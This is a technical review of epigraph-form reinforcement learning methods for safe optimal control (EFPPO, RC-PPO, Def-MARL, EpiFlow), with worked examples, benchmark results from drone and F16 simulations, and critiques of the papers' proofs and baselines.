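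The variable z adds a dimension to the problem. The boat has two coordinates, so the solver needs a three-dimensional grid. Altarovici and colleagues used 70 points in each direction, or 343,000 in total. At the same resolution, a system with 17 state variables would need 70¹⁸ points, about 10³³. According to So and Fan, grid methods are practical only up to about five continuous state variables.

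### The threshold as a shrinking budget

So and Fan replaced the grid with neural networks and continuous time with discrete steps. They write the next state as x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), where u_k is the control at step k. The cost l(x) is zero in the goal region and positive outside it. The constrained problem is:

minimize l(x₀) + l(x₁) + l(x₂) + … subject to h(x_k) ≤ 0 for every k

Minimizing this sum encourages the system to stabilize, because the sum over infinitely many steps is finite only if the costs shrink to zero. If l grows with distance from the goal, the system must then approach the goal region.

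With z as the threshold on the sum, the inner problem is:

Ṽ(x₀, z) = min over policies of max{ max over k of h(x_k), l(x₀) + l(x₁) + … − z }

So and Fan interpret z as a budget. After the first step the system has spent l(x₀), so z − l(x₀) is left for the remaining steps. The remaining problem has the same form as the original, with x₁ as its starting state and the reduced budget as its threshold. This gives the update and the recursion:

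z_{k+1} = z_k − l(x_k)

Ṽ(x_k, z_k) = min over u_k of max{ h(x_k), Ṽ(x_{k+1}, z_{k+1}) }

In this example, a drone must fly to a landing pad and stay there. The direct route crosses a no-fly zone, but a detour avoids it.

| Position | Cost l | Safety h |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | −0.5 |
| No-fly zone (direct route) | 1 | 0.5 |
| First point of the detour | 2 | −0.5 |
| Second point of the detour | 1 | −0.5 |
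| Landing pad | 0 | −1 |

The direct route costs 4 and the detour costs 6, so the lowest safe cost is 6. To test z = 6, we follow the budget forwards and then compute the values backwards. Leaving the start reduces the budget to 3. On the detour, the next two positions reduce it to 1 and then 0.

At the pad, h = −1 and there are no further costs, so the value is max{−1, 0 − 0} = 0. One step earlier it is max{−0.5, 0} = 0, and it stays at 0 back to the first point of the detour. On the direct route, the drone reaches the pad with a budget of 2 and a value of −1, but the no-fly zone raises the value to 0.5. The drone therefore takes the detour, and Ṽ at the start is max{−0.5, 0} = 0, so the threshold passes.

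| Threshold z | Budget left at the pad after the detour | Value of the direct route | Value of the detour | Ṽ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At z = 5 the best choice is the direct route, because entering the zone by 0.5 is a smaller violation than exceeding the budget by 1. A low threshold favours the main cost, and a high one favours safety. A threshold well above the optimum is harmful too, because reducing cost no longer improves the objective and the policy learns only to stay as far from danger as possible. In So and Fan's experiments with the object on a line, policies with a large z settled at the safest position and never went to the goal.

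### Why the recursion does not carry over to an RCMDP

Kitamura and colleagues could not use dynamic programming for their inner problem, although it also involves choosing a policy to minimize a maximum. The difference is easiest to see by imagining an opponent who chooses which term of the maximum counts. In the original definition of Ṽ, the opponent picks either the total cost or the safety value at one particular step, and does so at the start. The recursion lets the opponent wait and decide at each step whether to stop and count the current h or to continue. For a fixed policy and known deterministic dynamics, the opponent can predict the entire run, so waiting doesn't help and both versions have the same value.

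Random transitions change this. Suppose a coin toss sends a driver either to a road with a main cost of 2 and no toll, or to a road with a toll of 2 and no main cost, and both limits are 1. The expected main cost and the expected toll are both 1, so the largest violation is 0. But an opponent who waits for the toss can count the main cost on the first road and the toll on the second. The violation is then 1 on either road, so a recursion would give 1 instead of 0.

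Uncertainty about the model causes the same difficulty, because the opponent in an RCMDP must keep to one model and one cost for the entire run. With one known deterministic model, several limits on sums would still allow a recursion if the state included a separate budget for each limit.

The policies in So and Fan's method also differ from the stationary policies of an RCMDP because they depend on the remaining budget, which reflects how much the system has already used. Stationary policies have no such memory. The 3-SAT hardness proofs rely on this lack of memory and on having several models, so they do not apply to So and Fan's problem, which is difficult because of its number of state variables.

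### Training one policy for all thresholds

EpiRC-PGS runs a new policy optimization for every threshold it tests. So and Fan's algorithm, EFPPO, instead trains a single neural network π(x, z) that takes the threshold z as an input. EFPPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from runs of the current policy.

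Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw random starting states and random thresholds between 0 and an upper limit z_max.
2. Run the current policy in a simulator, reducing z by the cost at every step.
3. Estimate how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average, using the recursion for Ṽ in place of the usual sum of costs.
4. Update the policy and a second network that estimates Ṽ.

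Because of the maximum, some actions have no effect on the result. Once the drone has entered the no-fly zone, nothing it does afterwards can bring the largest violation below 0.5, so its later actions don't change the result as long as the rest of the route is safe and within budget. A version of the policy gradient formula proved by So and Fan leaves such actions out.

During training, the policy chooses actions at random so that it explores. For a random policy, So and Fan take the maximum at each step and then average, as in the coin-toss recursion. This method can overstate the largest violation of expected values. After training, they keep only the most likely action in each state and retrain the value network for this deterministic policy.

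Bisection then solves the outer problem with little computation. For a given starting state, it searches for the smallest z at which the value network's estimate of Ṽ is zero or less. Each test takes one evaluation of the network, and a few tens of tests find z almost to machine precision. To avoid this search during operation, So and Fan run it in advance for many random states and train a third network, z*(x), to predict the results. The final controller applies π(x, z*(x)).

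This controller looks up a new threshold at each state instead of tracking the remaining budget. With exact networks, the threshold would equal the remaining budget. In the drone example, the lowest safe costs along the detour are 6, 3, 1 and 0, and so are the remaining budgets.

More recent work also runs the search during operation. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) steers connected and autonomous vehicles with a controller that uses bisection on a learned safety estimate. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) uses separate safety estimates for the human and the robot. It finds the smallest acceptable threshold for each and uses the larger of the two, which favours safety more.

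An infinite sum of costs may be infinite, and a network cannot learn infinite values. To avoid this, So and Fan discount by γ = 0.97 per step, which changes the budget update to z_{k+1} = (z_k − l(x_k))/γ. They set z_max to, for example, 1.5 times the largest discounted cost seen in a short trial run.

Discounting weakens the link between cost and stability. A system that stays outside the goal forever at a cost of 0.1 per step now has a finite total cost of 3.3. The recursion in So and Fan's appendix also discounts h. This leaves its sign unchanged, but a violation of 1 that is 200 steps ahead contributes only 0.002 to Ṽ, which a neural network's error can easily hide. The controller may then respond too late to avoid the danger.

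### Tests up to a fighter jet

So and Fan tested EFPPO in simulation on four tasks. The simplest is the object on a line, now with limits on position and speed. In another, a point moves in a plane around an obstacle. In a third, a hopper, which is a one-legged robot with 12 state variables, must stop at a given place without falling over.

In the hardest task, an F16 fighter jet must descend to between 50 and 150 feet and stay in that range. It must also stay inside a corridor 400 feet wide, above the ground and below 1,000 feet. The model has 17 state variables and four controls, and it uses lookup tables for aerodynamic data, which rules out methods that need smooth dynamics.

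They compared EFPPO with several other methods:

- PPO with a penalty of 0, 1 or 10 times the violation added to the cost.
- CPPO, a Lagrangian method that adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller.
- PPO-SIS, which learns a safety certificate together with the policy.
- CLBF, which learns an energy-like function that should fall on the way to the goal and stay high in unsafe states. So and Fan used it only on the two small tasks.

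The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, then the percentage that spent the last 50 steps in the goal region.

| Method | Object on a line | Hopper | F16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 55 / 100 | 0 / 89 | 0 / 92 |
| PPO, penalty 1 | 61 / 100 | 68 / 66 | 66 / 74 |
| PPO, penalty 10 | 100 / 100 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| CPPO | 100 / 100 | 72 / 9 | 83 / 1 |
| PPO-SIS | 100 / 18 | 0 / 8 | – |
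| CLBF (better of two variants) | 96 / 18 | – | – |
| EFPPO | 100 / 100 | 83 / 84 | 82 / 84 |

The leading methods differ little on the small tasks. For the object on a line, So and Fan's figures put EFPPO's cost about 3 percent above that of unpenalized PPO and CPPO's about 5 percent above it. They nevertheless describe CPPO's cost as much larger, and write that EFPPO was the only constrained method to stabilize every run at a cost similar to unpenalized PPO's. PPO with a penalty of 10 was also safe and stable in every run, at a cost about 4 percent above unpenalized PPO's. In the plane, even unpenalized PPO stayed safe in every run and matched EFPPO's cost, so the obstacle made little difference.

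On the larger tasks, So and Fan emphasize the comparison with CPPO, in which EFPPO stabilized the hopper about ten times as often and the F16 about 70 times as often, with similar or better safety. These ratios are large mainly because CPPO almost never reached the goal. PPO with a penalty of 1 is a stronger baseline, and another penalty weight might have done better still, since they tried only three.

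The task requires a run to be both safe and stable, but the results give the two rates separately. For the F16, EFPPO's rates are 82.3 and 84.3 percent, so at least 66.6 percent of its runs were both safe and stable. PPO with a penalty of 1 was safe in 65.7 percent of runs, so at most 65.7 percent were both. The same calculation for the hopper gives at least 67.6 percent for EFPPO and at most 66.1 percent for PPO. EFPPO therefore had the better combined rate on both tasks, although the published figures don't include the spread across training runs.

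An unsafe run is not always the controller's fault. So and Fan drew the starting states for the hopper and the F16 from a rough box, and some of these may be impossible to save. They also ran the F16 policy with fixed thresholds:

| Threshold for the F16 | Safe | Stabilized |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Fixed at 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Predicted for each state, z*(x) | 82.3% | 84.3% |

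The policy with a threshold of 1.8 was safer than the final controller, so a safe policy exists for at least another 3 percent of starting states. According to So and Fan, the final controller falls short because of small errors in the network that predicts z*.

The outer problem contributed little in this test. Choosing a threshold for each state, rather than fixing it at 0, improved safety by 3.1 percentage points and stabilization by 0.6 points. With a threshold of 0, the inner problem minimizes the larger of the main cost and the worst violation, which is the same form as the fixed-scale problem of Ganguly and colleagues with a scale of 1. Most of EFPPO's advantage over the other methods on the F16 therefore came from minimizing this maximum, and a method that doesn't search for a threshold might have achieved nearly as much. The hopper is a clearer example of why the threshold can matter.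 In So and Fan's sample runs, the hopper fell over at z = 0, hopped very slowly and overshot the goal at z = 2.8, and stopped safely at z = 0.75.

Each step of the F16 test lasts 0.05 seconds, and the stability criterion requires the jet to hold its altitude for the last 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Because So and Fan do not report training times or hardware, the computation cannot be compared with that of the other methods. The controller runs fast because each step requires only one evaluation of the policy and one of the threshold network.

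### Assumptions and missing guarantees

EFPPO needs a simulator that can start from any state, but it does not need the simulator's equations or derivatives. *EpiFlow* (2026) removes the need for such a simulator by applying the epigraph form to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data.

EFPPO requires deterministic dynamics and a controller that observes the full state. So and Fan do not account for disturbances or model errors, and they note that such errors could make the learned controllers unsafe. EFPPO therefore handles constraints but lacks the robustness that defines an RCMDP.

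The Hamilton–Jacobi games suggest how to add it. A disturbance d would enter the recursion as a second choice at every step:

Ṽ(x, z) = min over u of max over d of max{ h(x), Ṽ(x′, z′) }

Here x′ and z′ are the next state and budget, which may depend on d. The opponent can choose a different d at every step. This suits gusts of wind, which change from moment to moment, but it may be too cautious for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the weight of the aircraft.

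The learned controller has no formal guarantee, even with a perfect simulator. So and Fan show that, under conditions on the cost, a policy's total cost can be used to prove stability from every state where that total is finite. But this result applies to the exact undiscounted total, and the set of such states may be tiny or empty. They leave the proof of stability for the optimal policy under safety constraints to future work. They say it is difficult to make useful statements about the convergence of practical deep reinforcement learning. Kitamura and colleagues also point out that this line of work did not establish global convergence.

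The most serious error is a learned value of zero or less at a state from which the controller is unsafe. The bisection then accepts a threshold it should reject. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, address this error in a related method that trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation of Altarovici and colleagues. They simulate the learned controller from many random starting points and look for cases where the network wrongly predicted safety. They use these cases to choose a stricter cut-off δ below zero, and the search for z accepts a threshold only if the learned value is at most δ.

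A statistical method called conformal prediction uses the simulations to bound the probability that a start is safe. For example, if 1,000 independent random starts below the cut-off all turn out safe, a standard binomial calculation gives 95 percent confidence that at least 99.7 percent of such starts are safe. Tayal and colleagues report that their controllers stayed safe in every test run on three systems. The bound applies to starts drawn at random from the same distribution, so it does not certify any particular start. Because it relies on simulated runs, it also does not cover differences between the simulator and the real system.

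## How has the approach been extended to reach-avoid tasks and several agents?

So and Fan's stabilize-avoid controllers keep a system at its goal indefinitely, but many tasks end on arrival. A delivery drone has to reach its destination once, without hitting anything, and should use as little energy as possible. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the epigraph form to such tasks:

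minimize c(x₀,u₀) + … + c(x_{T−1},u_{T−1}) subject to x_T being in the goal region and no state up to step T being unsafe

The arrival time T is free, so the policy may take longer if that saves energy.

### Why a weighted sum can choose the wrong policy

The usual approach rewards the system for reaching the goal and subtracts the cost times a weight w. In an example from So and colleagues, no weight works. Each run starts in A or B with equal probability.

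| Start | Action | Reaches a goal | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | yes | 10 | 10 |
| A | right | yes | 20 | 20 |
| B | left | yes | 30 | 20 |
| B | right | no | 0 | 0 |

The correct policy goes left from both starts, at an average cost of 20. The weighted sum favours left in A only if w is above 1, and left in B only if w is below 2/3.

A limit on the average cost fails too. With the limit at 20, the policy with the highest reward goes right in A and, two-thirds of the time, left in B. Its average reward is 16.7 (the paper gives 23.3 by mistake), compared with 15 for the correct policy, but it misses the goal in a sixth of runs.

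This example depends on giving twice as much reward for the higher-cost goal in A. A reward of 20 for every goal gives the correct policy for any positive w below 2/3, although So and colleagues argue that fixing the rewards would require knowing the best policy beforehand.

Discounting is a better reason to distrust the weighted sum, because it reduces the reward for arriving late. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the whole cost of a route is incurred at the first step. From one start, a fast route takes 50 steps and costs 30, while a slow one takes 100 steps and costs 10. From another start, the only route takes 100 steps and costs 40. With w = 1, the policy takes the slow route from the first start only if the reward is below 84, but it attempts the route from the second start only if the reward is above 109, so no single reward produces both choices.

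### A budget that must last until the goal

So and colleagues' algorithm, RC-PPO, adds two numbers to the state x. The first is the remaining budget z from So and Fan's method. The second, y, is −1 until the system enters an unsafe state and 1 from then on. A single function then describes success:

ĝ(x,y,z) = max{ g(x), Cy, −z }

Here g is zero or less only in the goal region, and C is a positive constant. ĝ is zero or less exactly when the system is at the goal, has never been unsafe and has not overspent. The value of a policy is the smallest ĝ along its run, which gives the recursion

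V(x,y,z) = min{ ĝ(x,y,z), V(x′,y′,z′) }

where the primes mark the next step. So and Fan's recursion takes a maximum because one unsafe moment ruins a run. This one takes a minimum because the system has to succeed only once, and y records whether it was unsafe on the way.

In the earlier drone example, the detour costs 6, so a budget of 6 runs out exactly as the drone lands and the run succeeds. The direct route leaves 2 of that budget, but it crosses the no-fly zone, so y is 1 on arrival and the run fails.

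As So and colleagues acknowledge, the minimum can give a safe policy and an unsafe one the same value when the goal is out of reach. For example, if the drone never gets closer to the goal than it was at the start, its value can be the same whether it hovers safely or crashes.

RC-PPO trains its networks as EFPPO does and then uses bisection to find the smallest budget with V ≤ 0 at each state.

Discounting can bias this search. To stabilize training, RC-PPO uses the discounted recursion V = (1−γ)ĝ + γ min{ĝ, V′}, where V′ is the value at the next step. Suppose γ is 0.99 and ĝ is 10 until the drone arrives at step 100. The value at the start is then 6.34 − 0.366z, where z is the budget left on arrival, so the search accepts the initial budget only if z is at least 17.3.

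So and colleagues prove that a γ close enough to 1 avoids such errors if every negative value of ĝ is at least a fixed distance below zero. They set g to −300 inside the goal region to create this gap. However, ĝ also includes −z, which approaches zero as the budget runs out, so the gap disappears near the optimum. The search can therefore choose too large a budget, and in their tests larger budgets led to faster runs with higher cost.

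### Energy savings in simulation

So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including a hopper, an F16 and a quadrotor flying through a windy city. When the other methods received a reward only on arrival, they rarely reached the goal. With an additional reward for getting closer, the best of them reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but at a higher cost. They report that RC-PPO's cost was up to 57 percent lower.

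The most detailed figures are for swinging a pendulum upright with a weak motor. Without noise, every method in this table reached the goal in every run. The last two columns show the cost when random noise disturbs the motor.

| Method | Cost | With small noise | With large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 41.4 | 132.9 |
| RESPO (a Lagrangian method) | 92.0 | 93.6 | 179.2 |
| PPO with a low cost weight | 97.7 | 98.6 | 150.2 |
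| CPPO with a medium cost limit | 223.2 | 220.5 | 209.0 |
| CRL (ignores the cost) | 228.3 | 229.1 | 261.1 |

RC-PPO saved energy by swinging the pendulum back and forth for longer. Without noise, it used 62 percent less energy than the next best method, but large noise reduced this advantage to 12 percent. The pendulum task has no unsafe states, so the noise test measures energy use and success but not safety.

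The cost limits that So and colleagues chose may have hurt the constrained baselines. The limits were a tenth, a third and the whole of RC-PPO's average cost, and the lower two may have been impossible to meet. The researchers also ran PPO with many settings of the goal reward, the cost weight and the penalty for being away from the goal. None matched RC-PPO's combination of cost and success rate, which is better evidence that tuning alone does not explain the difference.

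### Splitting the threshold among several agents

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams of robots, or agents. Each agent has only its own observations of its surroundings and information from nearby agents. The team shares one cost, such as the sum of the distances from each goal to its nearest agent, and every agent must stay safe at every step.

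The Def-MARL algorithm trains the agents together in a simulator and then lets each one act separately. Testing a threshold z normally requires the team's total cost, which depends on the state of the whole team. No single agent can observe that state, so the agents need a test that uses only local information.

Let π_z be the policy that solves the inner problem at threshold z. Zhang and colleagues prove that the smallest z for which π_z is safe gives the best policy, so they drop the cost from the test.

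Let J⋆ be the lowest cost of any safe policy. If z is at most J⋆, every safe policy has a cost of at least z, so its largest violation is its cost minus z. The inner problem then ranks safe policies by cost alone, and if its solution is safe, that solution has the lowest cost of any safe policy. At z = J⋆ the solution is always safe, so the search never needs to try a larger z.

The threshold found this way can be lower than the cost of the policy it selects. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, any threshold just above 5 selects C, which is safe but has a cost of 6.

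Each agent i looks for z_i, the smallest threshold at which its own safety estimate is zero or less. Connected agents then exchange their z_i values and all use the largest. Zhang and colleagues claim that this gives the same answer as a central search if the policy is optimal for every threshold and no two thresholds lead to the same cost.

These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose two drones choose a joint plan by setting one number s between 0 and 4. The plan costs 3 + s, and the larger of the drones' two safety violations is 3 − s. For thresholds from 0 to 8, the inner problem chooses s = z/2, so every threshold gives a different cost. The danger can still move from one drone to the other as the threshold rises:

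| Threshold z | Team cost | Violation of drone 1 | Violation of drone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

Drone 1 is safe at threshold 0, and drone 2 first becomes safe at 3. The larger of these is 3, but drone 1 is unsafe at that threshold, and the correct threshold is 6.

The published proof takes a lemma about the whole team, that its largest violation does not rise once the team is safe, and applies it to each agent separately. The split becomes exact under the added condition that an agent that is safe at one threshold stays safe at all higher ones.

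### Tests with simulated agents and real drones

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with penalty and Lagrangian methods on eight tasks in two simulators. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious of these methods and had a much lower cost. It used the same main settings for every task, whereas the best penalty weight for the other methods varied from task to task.

In these tests, each agent used its own threshold z_i, although the theorem requires agents to exchange thresholds and use the largest. Exchanging them made little difference in a separate comparison on six tasks with three agents. Between 97.9 and 99.0 percent of agents stayed safe without the exchange, and between 96.9 and 99.0 percent with it.

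The exchange may matter more for large teams. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with eight agents and tested it with 512 at the same density. Without the exchange, 99.5 percent of agents stayed safe, which leaves two or three unsafe agents in an average run. With it, 99.9 percent stayed safe, which leaves about one unsafe agent in every two runs.

Learning errors also affect safety, so Def-MARL uses a safety margin, ξ. During training, the safety value jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at the boundary of the unsafe region. At run time, an agent accepts a threshold only if its estimate of the safety value is at most −ξ. In a task where three agents spread out along a line, raising ξ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of safe agents from 93.4 to 100 percent and the cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

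The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones. The main comparison was with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a model of the drones. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close. Each method was run 16 times on each task.

| Method | Corridor: successful runs | Target: safe runs | Target: average steps out of view |
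|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 100% | 85.5 |
| Central MPC | 0% | 100% | 206 |
| Separate MPC for each drone | 62.5% | 43.75% | 251 |

Central MPC often sent only the nearest drone towards the goals. When Zhang and colleagues assigned a goal to each drone in advance, Central MPC's success rate in the corridor rose to 14 of 16 runs (87.5 percent). Def-MARL succeeded in all 16 without assigned goals, but a difference of two runs could easily be due to chance. In a test with seven drones, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine runs.

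Zhang and colleagues also say that Def-MARL can reach the global optimum, based on simulated runs in which the agents covered all the goals. Their convergence proof, like the one for RC-PPO, supports only convergence to a locally optimal policy. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) extends the multi-agent approach to continuous time.

### Learning from recordings or equations

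RC-PPO and Def-MARL learn by trial and error in a simulator. *EpiFlow* learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, which makes the threshold harder to learn. In So and Fan's recursion, z appears only as an input that changes from step to step. A network can satisfy this recursion while ignoring z and predicting only whether the system can stay safe. Such a network would accept every threshold from a safe state, however low.

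*EpiFlow* prevents this with a bound. In terms of costs, the value at (x, z) cannot be lower than either of two simpler quantities:

- the lowest possible cost from x when safety does not matter, minus z
- the smallest possible safety violation from x when cost does not matter

Two further networks estimate these quantities, and training penalizes the main network when its output falls below either one. In So and Fan's drone example, the lowest-cost route has a cost of 4 and the safest has a violation of −0.5. At z = 2 the bound is therefore 2, which correctly rules out that threshold. At z = 5 the bound is −0.5, although the true value is 0.5. The bound makes the network respond to z, but accuracy near the correct threshold of 6 still depends on the recursion.

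The recordings also contain no evidence about actions that nobody tried, so *EpiFlow* learns values only from recorded actions and trains its policy to stay close to them.

*EpiFlow* had few or no violations and competitive rewards on boat, robot and vehicle tasks, with 500 safe starting states per task in the main tests. On eight further running and circling tasks, it had the highest reward of the methods with no violations. A few violations remained on three tasks, including the hopper. The paper attributes them to sparse data near the edge of the unsafe region, where the network can output too ambitious a threshold.

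Tayal and colleagues assume that the system's equations are known, so they can train their value network without recordings or simulated runs. They draw random combinations of time, state and threshold and adjust the network until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Training starts near the final time, where the correct value is known, and gradually moves to earlier times. After training, they use simulated runs to set the stricter safety cut-off described earlier and to estimate how much the network's errors raise the cost.

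In the tests, a planning method with a safety filter was as safe as the epigraph-form controller but had a higher cost. This supports including cost and safety in the same value function, since a filter corrects unsafe actions without accounting for how the corrections affect later costs.

### What happens at run time

Like EFPPO, all four systems move the expensive optimization into training. They differ in what remains to be done when the controller is running.

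| System | What it learns | Search at run time | Training data and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | Policy and value for all budgets | Smallest budget at each state, unless another network predicts it | Simulated runs; up to 4 hours on a machine with four GPUs |
| Def-MARL | Shared policy, team cost and each agent's safety | Each agent's smallest safe threshold | Simulated runs; about 6 hours on one GPU |
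| *EpiFlow* | Values and a policy for the best threshold | None | Fixed recordings |
| Tayal and colleagues | Value for all thresholds | Smallest threshold at each state | Known equations; simulated runs only for checking |

In the hardware experiments, a laptop ran Def-MARL for the drones 50 times per second, which left 20 milliseconds for each round of searches and decisions. *EpiFlow* instead finds the thresholds during training, so each action takes one pass through the policy network.

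Training needs far more data. Def-MARL's settings imply 16,384 simulated steps per update, so 100,000 updates take about 1.6 billion steps. Collecting that many steps is practical in a fast simulator but not on real drones. For RC-PPO, So and colleagues give no corresponding figure.

None of the four systems guarantees performance over a set of possible models. Zhang and colleagues say that Def-MARL does not account for noise, disturbances or communication delays. Its hardware tests show that it tolerated the differences between one simulator and one set of drones, but they do not show how large a difference it could tolerate.

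RC-PPO's theory requires deterministic transitions. As So and colleagues note, this excludes domain randomization, a common way to prepare a controller for model errors by varying the simulator during training. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows random transitions and aims for policies that reach the goal safely with at least a required probability. Its condition for meeting that probability is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may reject policies that meet the requirement. Random transitions also differ from model uncertainty, since a policy can meet the required probability under one model and miss it under another.

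A robust recursion needs the worst next state that could follow each action, but offline data contain only the next state that occurred. *EpiFlow* points out that the worst case cannot be identified from such data. An engineer would have to add an assumption about the possible disturbances, which is the role of the uncertainty set in an RCMDP.
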